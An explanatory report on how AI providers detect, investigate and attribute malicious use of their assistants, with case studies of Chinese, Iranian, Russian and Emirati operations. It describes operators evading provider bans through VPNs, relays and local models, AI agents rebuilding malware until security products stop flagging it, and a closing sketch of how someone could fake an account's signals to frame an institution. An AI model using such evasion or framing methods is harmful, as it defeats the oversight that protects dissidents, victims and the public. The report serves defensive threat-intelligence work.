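# What adversaries reveal to AI assistants and how providers should use it

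## What a provider can see and why operators tell it things

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini normally runs on computers controlled by its provider, the company that offers it, so whatever a user types also reaches that company. This is also true when the user is an operator, meaning a person or group that uses an assistant for a harmful operation such as covert propaganda, hacking, surveillance, fraud or weapons work. Some operators are remarkably open about what they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. A few of its workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice, which depends on what a person does for a living.

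OpenAI and Anthropic both employ investigators who look for misuse, and both publish some of what they find. The investigators seek threat intelligence, which is verified knowledge of who is attacking, how and why, in a form that defenders can act on. An admission like the scammers' can contribute to that intelligence, and a provider has plenty of other evidence to compare it with.

### What reaches the provider

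A provider can see an operator's prompts and uploaded files. One user of likely Chinese origin, who was drafting emails with consulting offers to Americans, gave ChatGPT screenshots of a target's LinkedIn profile to make the email sound personal. Providers also see large amounts of code through coding agents, programs in which the model reads and edits a project's files and runs commands by itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group of Russian freelancers building software for a swarm of attack drones. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and test the code and save it directly into their project.

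A model by itself retains nothing between sessions, so an agent that works for weeks also stores its standing instructions in memory files and sends them to the model, and therefore to the provider, each session. One propaganda operation aligned with the MEK, an Iranian opposition group, used such files to store banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. Another, which Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, relied on a master file that set out the mission and named the senior officials who were to receive the work. Memory files may be the most informative thing an operator sends, because they are written to brief a model that starts each session without any context.

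Beside all this sits telemetry, the account data other than the conversation: network address, payment details, phone number, hours of use.

Sometimes a provider cannot tell who wrote a prompt, keeps no record of it, or never receives it. Resellers and relays pass other people's prompts to a provider and often hide who those people are. Under zero data retention, which some customers have, the provider does not store prompts or answers, so an investigator has little to review later. Operators can also run a model on their own machines. A Chinese developer of targeting software for electronic warfare did this while also using Claude, and Anthropic presumably never received the prompts that went only to the private model.

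### Three ways of giving something away

Stated disclosure is what an operator says outright in a prompt, such as their job, employer or plan. One user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. The user was part of a cluster of accounts that compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures.

Incidental disclosure comes from the material an operator pastes or connects, whatever the operator meant to reveal. A user in Pakistan, working for a network of fake commenters in Argentina, asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions someone had sent them. The instructions demanded 20 posts a day from every fake account and daily progress updates, so OpenAI learned the quota and that the user answered to someone.

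A provider can draw inferences from telemetry even when the user discloses nothing. The accounts behind the consulting offers wrote as staff of a Hong Kong company, but they connected through VPNs (services that mask a user's network address) and were mostly active during mainland Chinese business hours. Their prompts also used the simplified characters of the mainland, whereas Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. This last clue is incidental disclosure because it is in the text of the prompts.

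These kinds of evidence should be kept apart because they are unreliable in different ways. A statement can be a lie. One operator, who wrote a proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon, posed to Claude as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic judged that they were associated with a Chinese one. Pasted material is harder to fake, because an operator who wants a real document translated has to supply it, though the document may contain a subordinate's boasts. A provider still gets telemetry when an operator says nothing, but a VPN or a relay can obscure it, and many people work office hours in the same time zone. In practice investigators combine all three. Anthropic used account metadata and content flagged by its safeguards to connect the electronic warfare developer to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

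### Why operators say so much

An assistant gives better help to someone who explains their situation. A user of one of the accounts behind the consulting offers wanted to install a face-swapping program. The user said that they meant to use its live face-swap function, asked for simple steps because they were a novice, and uploaded a screenshot of their computer's hardware specifications. Each detail improved the answer. Leaving them out would have slowed the user down, and the user had no visible reason to do so.

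Much of the work operators give AI assistants is also clerical, and it reveals how their organizations run. The Cambodian romance scammers had ChatGPT translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, track the performance of departments with names like "Reception Team", and write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount to aim for in the final extraction. A second Cambodian network, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), used ChatGPT for records of employees' debts, salary deductions and fines, and for discussions of visa overstays. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a group of Russian propagandists who used it mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI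 Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

A provider can learn things from a covert influence operation's internal reports that its published articles hide. Such an operation tries to sway opinion while concealing who is behind it, so it puts its effort into disguising what it publishes. But someone writing a progress report to a boss wants credit, so the report tends to name the operation, count the posts and list the successes, probably with some inflation. Operators wrote these reports before AI assistants existed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the operators the company banned repeatedly fitted AI into their existing workflows instead of building new ones around it. Those workflows already included documents such as progress reports.

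Operators also tell assistants things because the exchange feels private, though this reason is harder to document. In *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, CNN's Lyngaas relayed OpenAI's account of an official who used ChatGPT "like a diary". That describes how the official used it, but we can only guess who the official thought could read it. Other operators' behaviour also suggests a sense of privacy. A self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used a VPN to get around Anthropic's ban on Russian users, then had Claude write briefings to the bureau's director that explicitly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. Someone who does this seems to see the provider only as a barrier to get around, and to forget that it can also read what they write.

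### How a conversation becomes intelligence

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short page on how the company's investigators work, lists the steps as detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting, strengthening and sharing. A case from May 2026 went through most of them.

A classifier, an automated model that scores conversations for signs of prohibited use, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways relevant to how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Staff then reviewed the blocked exchanges. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the research was to take place at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to open a full investigation, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request.

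Many cases start with a lead from outside the provider. WhatsApp supplied the lead to the second Cambodian scam network, and OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a Kenyan operator who had come back after a ban. In 2024 a security team outside OpenAI noticed a suspected Chinese group, SweetSpecter, sending malicious emails to OpenAI's employees. OpenAI looked into the servers behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts using the same ones, without anyone in the group having to confess anything.

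People carry out the investigations. In the chikungunya case, they traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, routed its traffic through US infrastructure to get around Anthropic's regional blocks, and used a zero data retention service to hide content. An investigation can lead well beyond its starting point. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how examining some AI-generated posts led to a fake think tank with a website of copied academic work.

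It is hard to tell how much of the activity humans read. Anthropic says only that its investigators "review the activity". Investigators must have read some documents word for word, since OpenAI's February 2026 report reproduces a letter to a scam victim with redactions that the caption credits to its investigators. But when a network of deceptive dating apps put about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, Anthropic based its findings about the model's behaviour there on sampled exchanges. Software also does part of the reading. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) says that the company's security teams used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise the chats of SweetSpecter's accounts. It adds that AI tools cut some steps of analysis from days to minutes, though the work still took intensive human judgement throughout. How closely a provider looks, and how long it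 keeps what it sees, depends on its design choices and on the law.

Attribution is a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who is behind an operation. Investigators base it on the conversations, the telemetry and public sources, but this evidence is not always conclusive. Anthropic had high confidence in the Emirati link, but only low confidence that a user recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. In the anti-torpedo case, it could not name a specific entity.

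Disruption mostly means banning accounts. Anthropic banned those connected with the chikungunya platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The platform's developer was back within days. A ban can also come too late to matter much, as it did with a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system kept running after the ban because it used local models on local machines.

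The findings then go to the wider safeguards team, which uses them to improve classifiers, policies and the product. The provider often shares findings outside the company as indicators, which are traces such as a domain, an account name or a file signature that defenders can search for or block without having seen the conversation. After tracing about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, Anthropic released a sample of the sites and a technical identifier that tied the network to a single account.

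### What platforms and security firms see

A social media platform usually first sees an influence operation when its posts are already circulating. Anthropic may see the same operation earlier, while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material, but it no longer sees them once the campaign goes live.

The idea that AI companies have a distinct vantage point goes back at least to OpenAI's 2024 report, which observed that operators mostly used its models in an intermediate phase, after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they released finished posts or malware. Email and internet companies are upstream of that phase, and social media platforms are downstream. The report's best example is an Iranian operation called STORM-2035. Microsoft had exposed some of its web domains, and OpenAI used Microsoft's findings to identify related activity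 on ChatGPT, where the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram. OpenAI passed this on, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign that targeted Scotland, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

A security firm typically starts from the victim's machine, with the malware on it and the traffic leaving it. One Russian espionage operation has been visible from both the victims' side and the operators' side. Its operators took over vendors of hotel guest Wi-Fi and used them to deliver malware to guests. Microsoft published a report on the method in July 2026. Anthropic could watch the operators' AI agents check whether security products had flagged the malware and rebuild it until those products no longer flagged it. On a victim's machine, the rebuilt versions would probably look like one unfamiliar program after another.

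The "intermediate phase" description is out of date for hacking. AI directly executed or orchestrated a majority of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, so the provider now sees commands running inside the victim's network as well as the preparation. The description still fits propaganda well.

A provider can't easily see what effect an operation has. OpenAI cautioned that its main evidence of how much money the romance scam made was the scammers' own inputs, which it could not verify. A provider also sees only the work done on its own service. A Russian user who wrote articles about African politics in ChatGPT asked it for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini.

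The cases of 2025 and 2026 bear on four questions about what operators tell AI assistants. The first is how much of what providers know comes from these disclosures, since a tip or a shared server can also expose an operator who discloses nothing. The second is how reliable the disclosures are, since they come from people who deceive others for a living and flatter their bosses. The third is how long providers can count on them, since Anthropic already finds operators removing codenames and metadata from their documents. The fourth is what limits apply to a provider's use of them, since the scam network's files included its workers' debts and visa problems, and some of those workers may have been victims of trafficking.

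## The police-linked user who had ChatGPT edit reports on covert operations

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead anyway.

OpenAI linked the account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, banned it, and published the case in February 2026. The user wanted a little help with planning, but mostly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic reports on what they called "cyber special operations", meaning covert influence operations against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. This one person's editing requests gave OpenAI a description of a program with at least hundreds of staff, and investigators put a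 good deal of work into checking how much of it to believe.

### The campaign against Takaichi

Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user proposed a response in six parts:

- post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them;
- criticise her stance on immigrants, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents;
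- build up online pressure over the cost of living, using fake accounts and co-opting local internet users;
- accuse her of far-right leanings;
- stoke anger about US tariffs, to distract from relations with China;
- spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

The later status report covered the first five parts and left out Inner Mongolia. In it, the user claimed that the operation had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support and had launched a set of hashtags, one of which translates as "right-wing symbiont".

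OpenAI's investigators searched for this unusual hashtag and found a small number of posts using it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, starting in late October 2025. Accounts posted it with memes, including a doctored photograph of Takaichi beside a Japanese nationalist leader and complaints about US tariffs hurting Japanese farming. The accounts' creation dates also clustered around late October. In November, a second version of the hashtag appeared, with the same meaning in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel posted versions of the same video under both hashtags, so the operators had probably corrected their wording.

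Hardly anyone saw the operation's posts. By late November, no version of that video had more than four views. Tweets and Pixiv posts typically had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. These figures probably miss some activity, because the user reported that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. But accounts removed that early are unlikely to have built much of an audience.

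### What else the user described

The user discussed much more than the Takaichi campaign, referring at different times to more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. These were sorted under themes such as manipulating narratives and exploiting platforms. Some were ordinary trolling, such as flooding a conversation with irrelevant posts. Others were much nastier, such as hacking dissidents' livestreams or targeting their families and mental health.

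Some of the work happened offline. The user described how officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers had put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters online as if they were authentic. The user also said that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law.

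In one draft report, the user wrote that 300 operators in their province worked on influence operations. In other updates, the user mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI based its estimate of "at least hundreds" of staff on these statements. The user also reported thousands of accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms, millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, and tens of thousands of posts on foreign ones.

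The teams apparently used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, content and internal documents, relying mainly on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In one monthly report the user named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two language models from Chinese companies, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not see the prompts sent to these models. It learned about this part of the program only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit a monthly report.

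### Checking the claims

Some of the user's claims named a target, a website or an event, so investigators could look for traces of them on the open internet. Besides the Takaichi hashtag, OpenAI reports these matches:

| What the user described | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| A website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents | The same phrase on the logo of a site that OpenAI had already exposed in May 2024 |
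| A fake obituary and gravestone photos for the dissident Jie Lijian | A Voice of America report from October 2023 on a wave of such posts, and an X account that tweeted an obituary that August |
| Thousands of abusive reports against the X account of a critic, Hui Bo, and dozens of lookalike accounts | A restriction on Hui's real account as of November 29, 2025, and lookalikes at the top of the search results |
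| Fake accounts in dissidents' names on Bluesky, another social network | Five accounts resembling Hui's, all with the same creation date in December 2024 |
| False claims tying Wang Dan and two other dissidents to a sex scandal | Posts naming the same three people on blogs, Reddit, YouTube and elsewhere, apparently from mid-2023 onward |

A match of this kind shows that something like the described activity took place, but not that the user's colleagues were responsible. For example, X restricted Hui's account, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the abusive reports. Several of the events were also public knowledge before OpenAI's investigation, so an official could have used them to pad a report. OpenAI lists its matches without saying how many other claims it checked and could not match.

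The Takaichi case is stronger evidence because the user set out the plan in mid-October, before investigators saw any of the posts. The user later supplied a rare hashtag that appeared on newly created accounts. Someone falsely claiming credit for another group's campaign could not have described it in that much detail in advance.

Investigators also connected this campaign to earlier targets. On November 19, one X account posted five tweets with the Takaichi hashtag. Its only previous activity was nine replies in January to a tweet by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident better known as Teacher Li. The replies insulted Li and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, and the ChatGPT user had described attacks on both.

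The "exhibition hall" website is further evidence of this. OpenAI had linked it to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence network that Meta attributed in 2023 to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Posting the Takaichi memes on Blogspot and Pixiv also resembled earlier Spamouflage activity.

The user is the only source for the staffing figures, the list of tactics and the use of local models, as well as for the fake immigration officials and nearly everything else that happened offline. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents with fake accounts, hacking into livestreams and trying to recruit sympathetic influencers. Those accusations make the user's account believable in outline, but they don't establish whether the province had 300 operators or 100.

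### Why work reports reveal so much

The police-linked user's reports covered the operations' aims, staffing, methods and claimed successes, little of which would show in a propaganda post. They also linked events that outsiders had seen only separately, such as false death notices in 2023 and a Japanese hashtag in 2025.

The Russian operation behind the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank, shows what investigators can miss without such documents. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts, and told it to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI describes no reports to superiors in that case, although one operator repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of Telegram channels. Investigators found the institute through the social media posts, but they could not determine how the operators in Russia were related to a handful of real people in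 Israel who may have represented the institute, which an internal report might have explained.

In June 2025, OpenAI had already reported the same kind of paperwork from "Sneer Review", a likely Chinese operation named after its campaign against a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The operators had ChatGPT write dozens of critical comments about the game, then a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. They also had it write a performance review of their own operation. The review listed timelines, target platforms and account maintenance tasks, beginning with an instruction to log in to each account and verify its activity.

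This review was easier to check than the police-linked user's reports because the operators had also used ChatGPT for the posts. OpenAI could find those posts on TikTok, X and other sites, and the network's behaviour closely matched the procedures in the review. The review was much less helpful for identifying the operators. One user said in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this.

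A year later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more clusters of accounts that likely originated in the People's Republic of China (PRC). The operators of the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. They were likely a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. In their work reports, they explained how they meant to keep accounts active on American platforms. In one report, on Facebook, they recommended building personas around daily life, having accounts interact so that engagement looked organic, buying ads alongside the unpaid posts, and keeping backup accounts. They also recommended running the accounts separately so that Facebook would not detect the coordination.

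The document is more useful to a platform than a list of fake accounts. The operators could replace the accounts in an afternoon, but the document describes how they would build the replacements and which of Facebook's defences worried them.

The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Its operators also had ChatGPT edit work reports, but OpenAI says little about what was in them. OpenAI's clues about the operators came from their other prompts. They asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and police-related incidents, using the vocabulary of China's public security system. One user called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. But OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

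The work reports are better evidence of what the team intended than of what it achieved. OpenAI put the June 2026 activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates the spread of influence operations from 1 to 6. The posts it found attracted little or no engagement, and the examples it describes were on X. The careful Facebook strategy may refer to work that investigators did not find, or that the team had not yet done. OpenAI also had more of a stake in this case than usual, because fake accounts connected to "Tech and Tariffs" had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The company stresses the significance of both campaigns despite their tiny audiences.

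Earlier publicity did not stop operators from using ChatGPT for internal reports. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Iranians behind a set of invented journalists also had ChatGPT draft such reports. That case dates from October 2026, more than a year after OpenAI published the "Sneer Review" performance review.

### Do the reports exaggerate?

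Some operators did pad their reports. The clearest evidence comes from the Russian propagandists who used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, an operation OpenAI calls "Dark Clark". *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that some of the reports overstated the group's successes or took credit for events it had no part in.

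Other claims by the same group proved accurate. The operators told their superiors that they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They then claimed to have placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media. According to Lautman, OpenAI confirmed that the articles had appeared, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest level it had reported disrupting. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports also exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

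It can be hard to tell whether an operator's claim is an empty boast or evidence of who they are. The "Dark Clark" operators claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier reporting had linked that story to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group. The claim may be true if "Dark Clark" is part of Politology, but OpenAI could not determine whether the same organization was behind both.

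The police-linked user also recorded setbacks that would not have pleased a superior. They reported the loss of nearly 200 accounts in the Takaichi campaign and quoted an official who admitted that an attempt to get a social media account removed with forged US court documents had not been carried through. In one update, they wrote that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of these posts, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. Admitting setbacks can also serve a purpose, such as supporting a request for more staff, but these admissions make it unlikely that the reports as a whole were written only to impress superiors.

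The likelihood of exaggeration also depends on the kind of claim. A superior can look up a hashtag or visit a website, so inventing one is risky. Even sales pitches, where the motive to exaggerate is stronger, can be accurate on such points. For example, a Philippine marketing company told prospective clients that it had created five TikTok channels to promote President Marcos, and OpenAI found all five. Staff numbers are harder for an outsider to judge, though a superior presumably has some idea of how many people they employ.

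Claims about effects deserve the most suspicion, because operators can mislead their superiors with accurate numbers. In one part of "Sneer Review", the operators generated 220 comments for a TikTok video smearing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, and the video displayed 199. An operator could have truthfully reported 199 comments to a boss, even though the operation itself had written most of them.

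The police-linked user claimed that harassment had made dissidents lose followers, post less, or give up entirely. OpenAI found that three of the X accounts the user had named as targets, including those of Li Ying and Hui Bo, were still active at the end of November 2025. But it warned against taking the claims lightly. This seems right, because if someone stops posting after police visit their parents, an investigator looking at social media can see that the account has gone quiet but not why.

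### What the refusal achieved

ChatGPT's refusal denied the user some planning advice, but the campaign still went ahead with five of its six parts and was online within about two weeks. The refusal didn't cause the campaign's failure either. ChatGPT might have caught the awkward Japanese in the first hashtag, but a better hashtag would probably have gone just as unnoticed, because it would still have been posted from new accounts that platforms kept removing.

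Another case in the same OpenAI report supports this. A Russian operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the follower counts probably mattered more than the AI-written text. If so, a platform does more damage to an operation by removing established accounts than a model does by declining to write for it.

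The user could also use other models. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the campaign likely used locally hosted Chinese models. In its written report, OpenAI says only that the posts did not appear to come from its own models. Someone was certainly using AI, since a Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated.

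The refusal was also narrow. OpenAI mentions it only in connection with the planning request, and the user kept bringing in reports about harassing dissidents. In the June 2026 cases, ChatGPT likewise refused some requests and fulfilled others. It refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying but did write the complaints about electricity prices, which closely resemble what an ordinary worried householder might request. When a "Tech and Tariffs" user asked for a concept for a system to monitor what "key persons" post online, the model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, according to OpenAI, and no ideas for collecting it.

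The user's return gave OpenAI more useful intelligence than the original request. If OpenAI had banned the account in mid-October, it would have had a plan but no hashtag, and it might never have recognised the campaign. A ban would also have stopped ChatGPT from editing reports for someone who documented the intimidation of dissidents. OpenAI's description of the case gives no date for the ban, so outsiders can't tell whether the company knowingly let the user continue or hadn't noticed them yet.

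## The Iranian propaganda offices that named themselves to Claude

OpenAI described the police-linked user only as an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. Anthropic was more specific in September 2026, when it publicly named an Iranian state institution behind each of three accounts it had banned for covert propaganda.

Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users tried to hide their location by connecting through VPNs and using foreign phone numbers to register and verify their accounts. But they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in their conversations with Claude. Anthropic tracks the three accounts as GTG-34001 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for an actor it has seen misusing AI).

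Stated disclosure is rarely clearer than this. But it is only what three strangers typed into a chatbot, and a company that publishes it is accusing a government of running covert propaganda.

### What the three offices were doing

The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO) belongs to Iran's Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance and has a network of cultural attachés. The ICCO user had Claude produce ministerial documents with official ICCO branding, including a nine-part portfolio of influence work abroad and complete organizational plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. The user wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the stories they spread.

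The Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in northeastern Iran, ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Its leaders operated a "content factory" named Manjanegh, or Catapult. Dozens of activists there rewrote the public reports of Iran's security services under personas with no visible connection to those services. The office then paid to promote the rewritten reports on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, some of them tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military.

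The Bina Cultural Observatory is part of a separate body, the Islamic Propaganda Organization. Anthropic linked its account to a director-level official. The user wrote messages in the official voice of an IRGC spokesperson. The network also attributed false claims to American research institutes such as RAND and Brookings during a campaign about the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel.

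All three users tied their work to "Jihad al-Tabyin", or explanatory jihad, a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. They used Claude for manuals, personas, posting schedules and databases of targets, much as a government department uses its planning staff. Anthropic found some of the resulting content on the Iranian messaging platform Eitaa and elsewhere, and placed the operation in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale.

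### From a claim to an attribution

An investigator can start by asking why a user would make such a claim. The Iranian users had a practical reason, since Claude could hardly draft a ministry's portfolio without knowing which ministry it was for. But admitting that they were in Iran also exposed them to a ban. This makes the claim more credible, just as courts sometimes give extra weight to statements that damage the person making them. That reasoning applies much less to someone who claims an impressive title while asking for help that Claude normally refuses.

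The claim then has to fit everything else the user sent. The Iranian users' documents had institutional footers, and the language of the state doctrine appeared in both their sessions and their internal planning documents. A footer is weaker evidence than it looks, since anyone can paste in a logo or ask Claude to add one. Anthropic does not say whether the footers came from existing office templates. Telemetry is harder to fake, but Anthropic cites it only for the Bina account and does not say which signals it used. The VPNs and foreign phone numbers are consistent with an Iranian user, but many other people use them too.

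Investigators also look for public evidence, which is easy to overrate. Anthropic found public sources confirming the roles of the two people who led the Mashhad command room, whom it calls the strategic architect and the commander. The user therefore described a real organization with real leaders, but may not have worked there, because an impostor could have read the same sources.

There must also be evidence connecting the account to the institution. For the Bina official, telemetry provided it. For Mashhad, the best published evidence is that IRGC-aligned channels carried the operation's content. The published case against the ICCO is the weakest of the three, because Anthropic offers only the user's own statements, the branding and a general reference to public corroboration of the people involved. Anthropic may well have more evidence than it published.

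Finally, the investigators should say how sure they are. Anthropic gives no level of confidence for GTG-34001. It writes that each user worked "within or on behalf of" the named institution, which leaves open whether they were employees or contractors. It does state a level in several other cases, but the level does not depend simply on how openly the operators identified themselves:

| Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | What the operators disclosed | Stated confidence |
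|---|---|---|
| Three Iranian propaganda offices | Their locations, institutions and roles, repeatedly | None given |
| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence operation | One user's job as an information security officer for the state | None given |
| Officials of the United Arab Emirates | A file naming senior officials as recipients | High |
| Iranian paramilitary security bodies, behind 16 accounts | Work done in response to requests from senior officials | High |
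| A contractor monitoring public opinion for Chinese government clients | Briefings written for officials | Medium |
| A contractor for Chinese state security, recruiting in Syria | Bids to sell surveillance platforms to government clients | Low |

The confidence levels also apply to different questions. In the public opinion case, Anthropic had medium confidence that the operator was a contractor, but high confidence that the same operator ran two clusters of accounts. Shared infrastructure can connect two clusters even if the operator never says who it is, but it is much less help in distinguishing a government office from a company that the office hired.

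### Cases with less to go on

The self-described information security officer gave Anthropic a weaker starting point than the Iranians did. The job title suggests a state employee, but information security officers normally protect computer systems. This user's cluster of accounts (GTG-14020) profiled religious figures. Most of the evidence for state involvement comes from what the accounts did. Their targets matched the priorities of the Chinese bodies that manage religion, and their dossier templates included a section for each target's "grab handles", a term those bodies use for leverage.

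A contractor or an ambitious research institute could have used the same templates. Anthropic reports no outside corroboration of the user's job and names no institution. It says only that it believes the accounts were linked to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government, which seems about as strong a claim as this evidence supports.

In the Emirati case (GTG-84002), the operator revealed the most in a master file of instructions for an AI persona called "Deadshot". The file, which the operator reused across hundreds of sessions, described a mission "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". People tend to be accurate when they write instructions for a machine to follow. But the senior officials named in the file as recipients may not have ordered the work or even received it, since a consultant hoping to win a contract might write the same file.

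Anthropic adds that the operator paid for the network of about 300 social media accounts that amplified the campaign. This makes a speculative sales pitch less likely, but Anthropic does not explain how it ruled that out, or what else supports its high confidence in a link to government officials. It goes further in the case study's heading, where it calls the operation "UAE-directed".

The user who recruited informants among Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) apparently never named an employer, so Anthropic had to rely on the Chinese-language prompts, the choice of targets and the user's other business. The user looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, and only someone working with Chinese domestic security could use those relatives as leverage. The user also drafted brochures and bids for surveillance platforms, which suggests a company selling to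 the state.

Anthropic has low confidence about whether the user was a contractor or a state organ, but it describes the operation as government-aligned without hedging. A disclosure by the operator can fill this kind of gap, because an operator's targets can indicate whose interests the work serves but rarely show who pays the operator.

One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news favouring the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. Some of the stories also suited Indian interests. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved and no evidence that any state directed or funded the work. An investigator who considered only whose interests the stories served could have blamed either the party or India.

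### False and unverifiable self-descriptions

Users have reasons to invent an employer, such as getting past a refusal. The user who posed as a US manufacturer while working on an anti-torpedo weapon (GTG-17001) may have wanted the work to sound more legitimate to an American company's model.

The documents contradicted the claim. The user had Claude write a Chinese-language specification intended to win approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer, and then a Chinese proposal of more than 200 pages. The user also had Claude compare the weapon with American systems and write a Chinese briefing on the US Navy. These documents suggested that a manufacturer hoping to supply the Chinese navy was behind the work, but they did not identify which one.

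Members of the Russian drone team (GTG-27005) said they had received money from Russia's Ministry of Defence, its Advanced Research Foundation and its National Technology Initiative, but Anthropic could not verify any of this. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the team, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. It judged that the members had ties to a regional university but were not a state entity.

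The funding claim could still be true, since governments do pay freelancers, or it could be an exaggeration meant for clients. The difference matters because the team was designing drones that could select a person as a target and detonate without human approval. If Anthropic had repeated the claim as fact, it would have announced that the Russian Defence Ministry was paying for such a weapon.

### How someone could lay a false trail

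The anti-torpedo user lied to hide. A more dangerous liar would want Anthropic to find the account and blame somebody else.

A foreign intelligence service could frame the ICCO by opening an account through a VPN, connecting from an Iranian address once or twice as if by mistake, and working Tehran office hours. It could write in Persian, paste in the ICCO's logo, pose as an official whose name and title are public, and ask for something bad enough to set off a classifier. An investigator would then find that the account's claim matched the footers and that the official existed.

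Anthropic describes no case like this, but it does describe an operation with the necessary skills. A propaganda operation aligned with the MEK, the Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The operators then posed as him to talk with his contacts, who apparently didn't realize it wasn't him. The operators were trying to reach people inside Iran, and nothing suggests that they framed anyone, but the same method could produce a convincing imitation of a civil servant.

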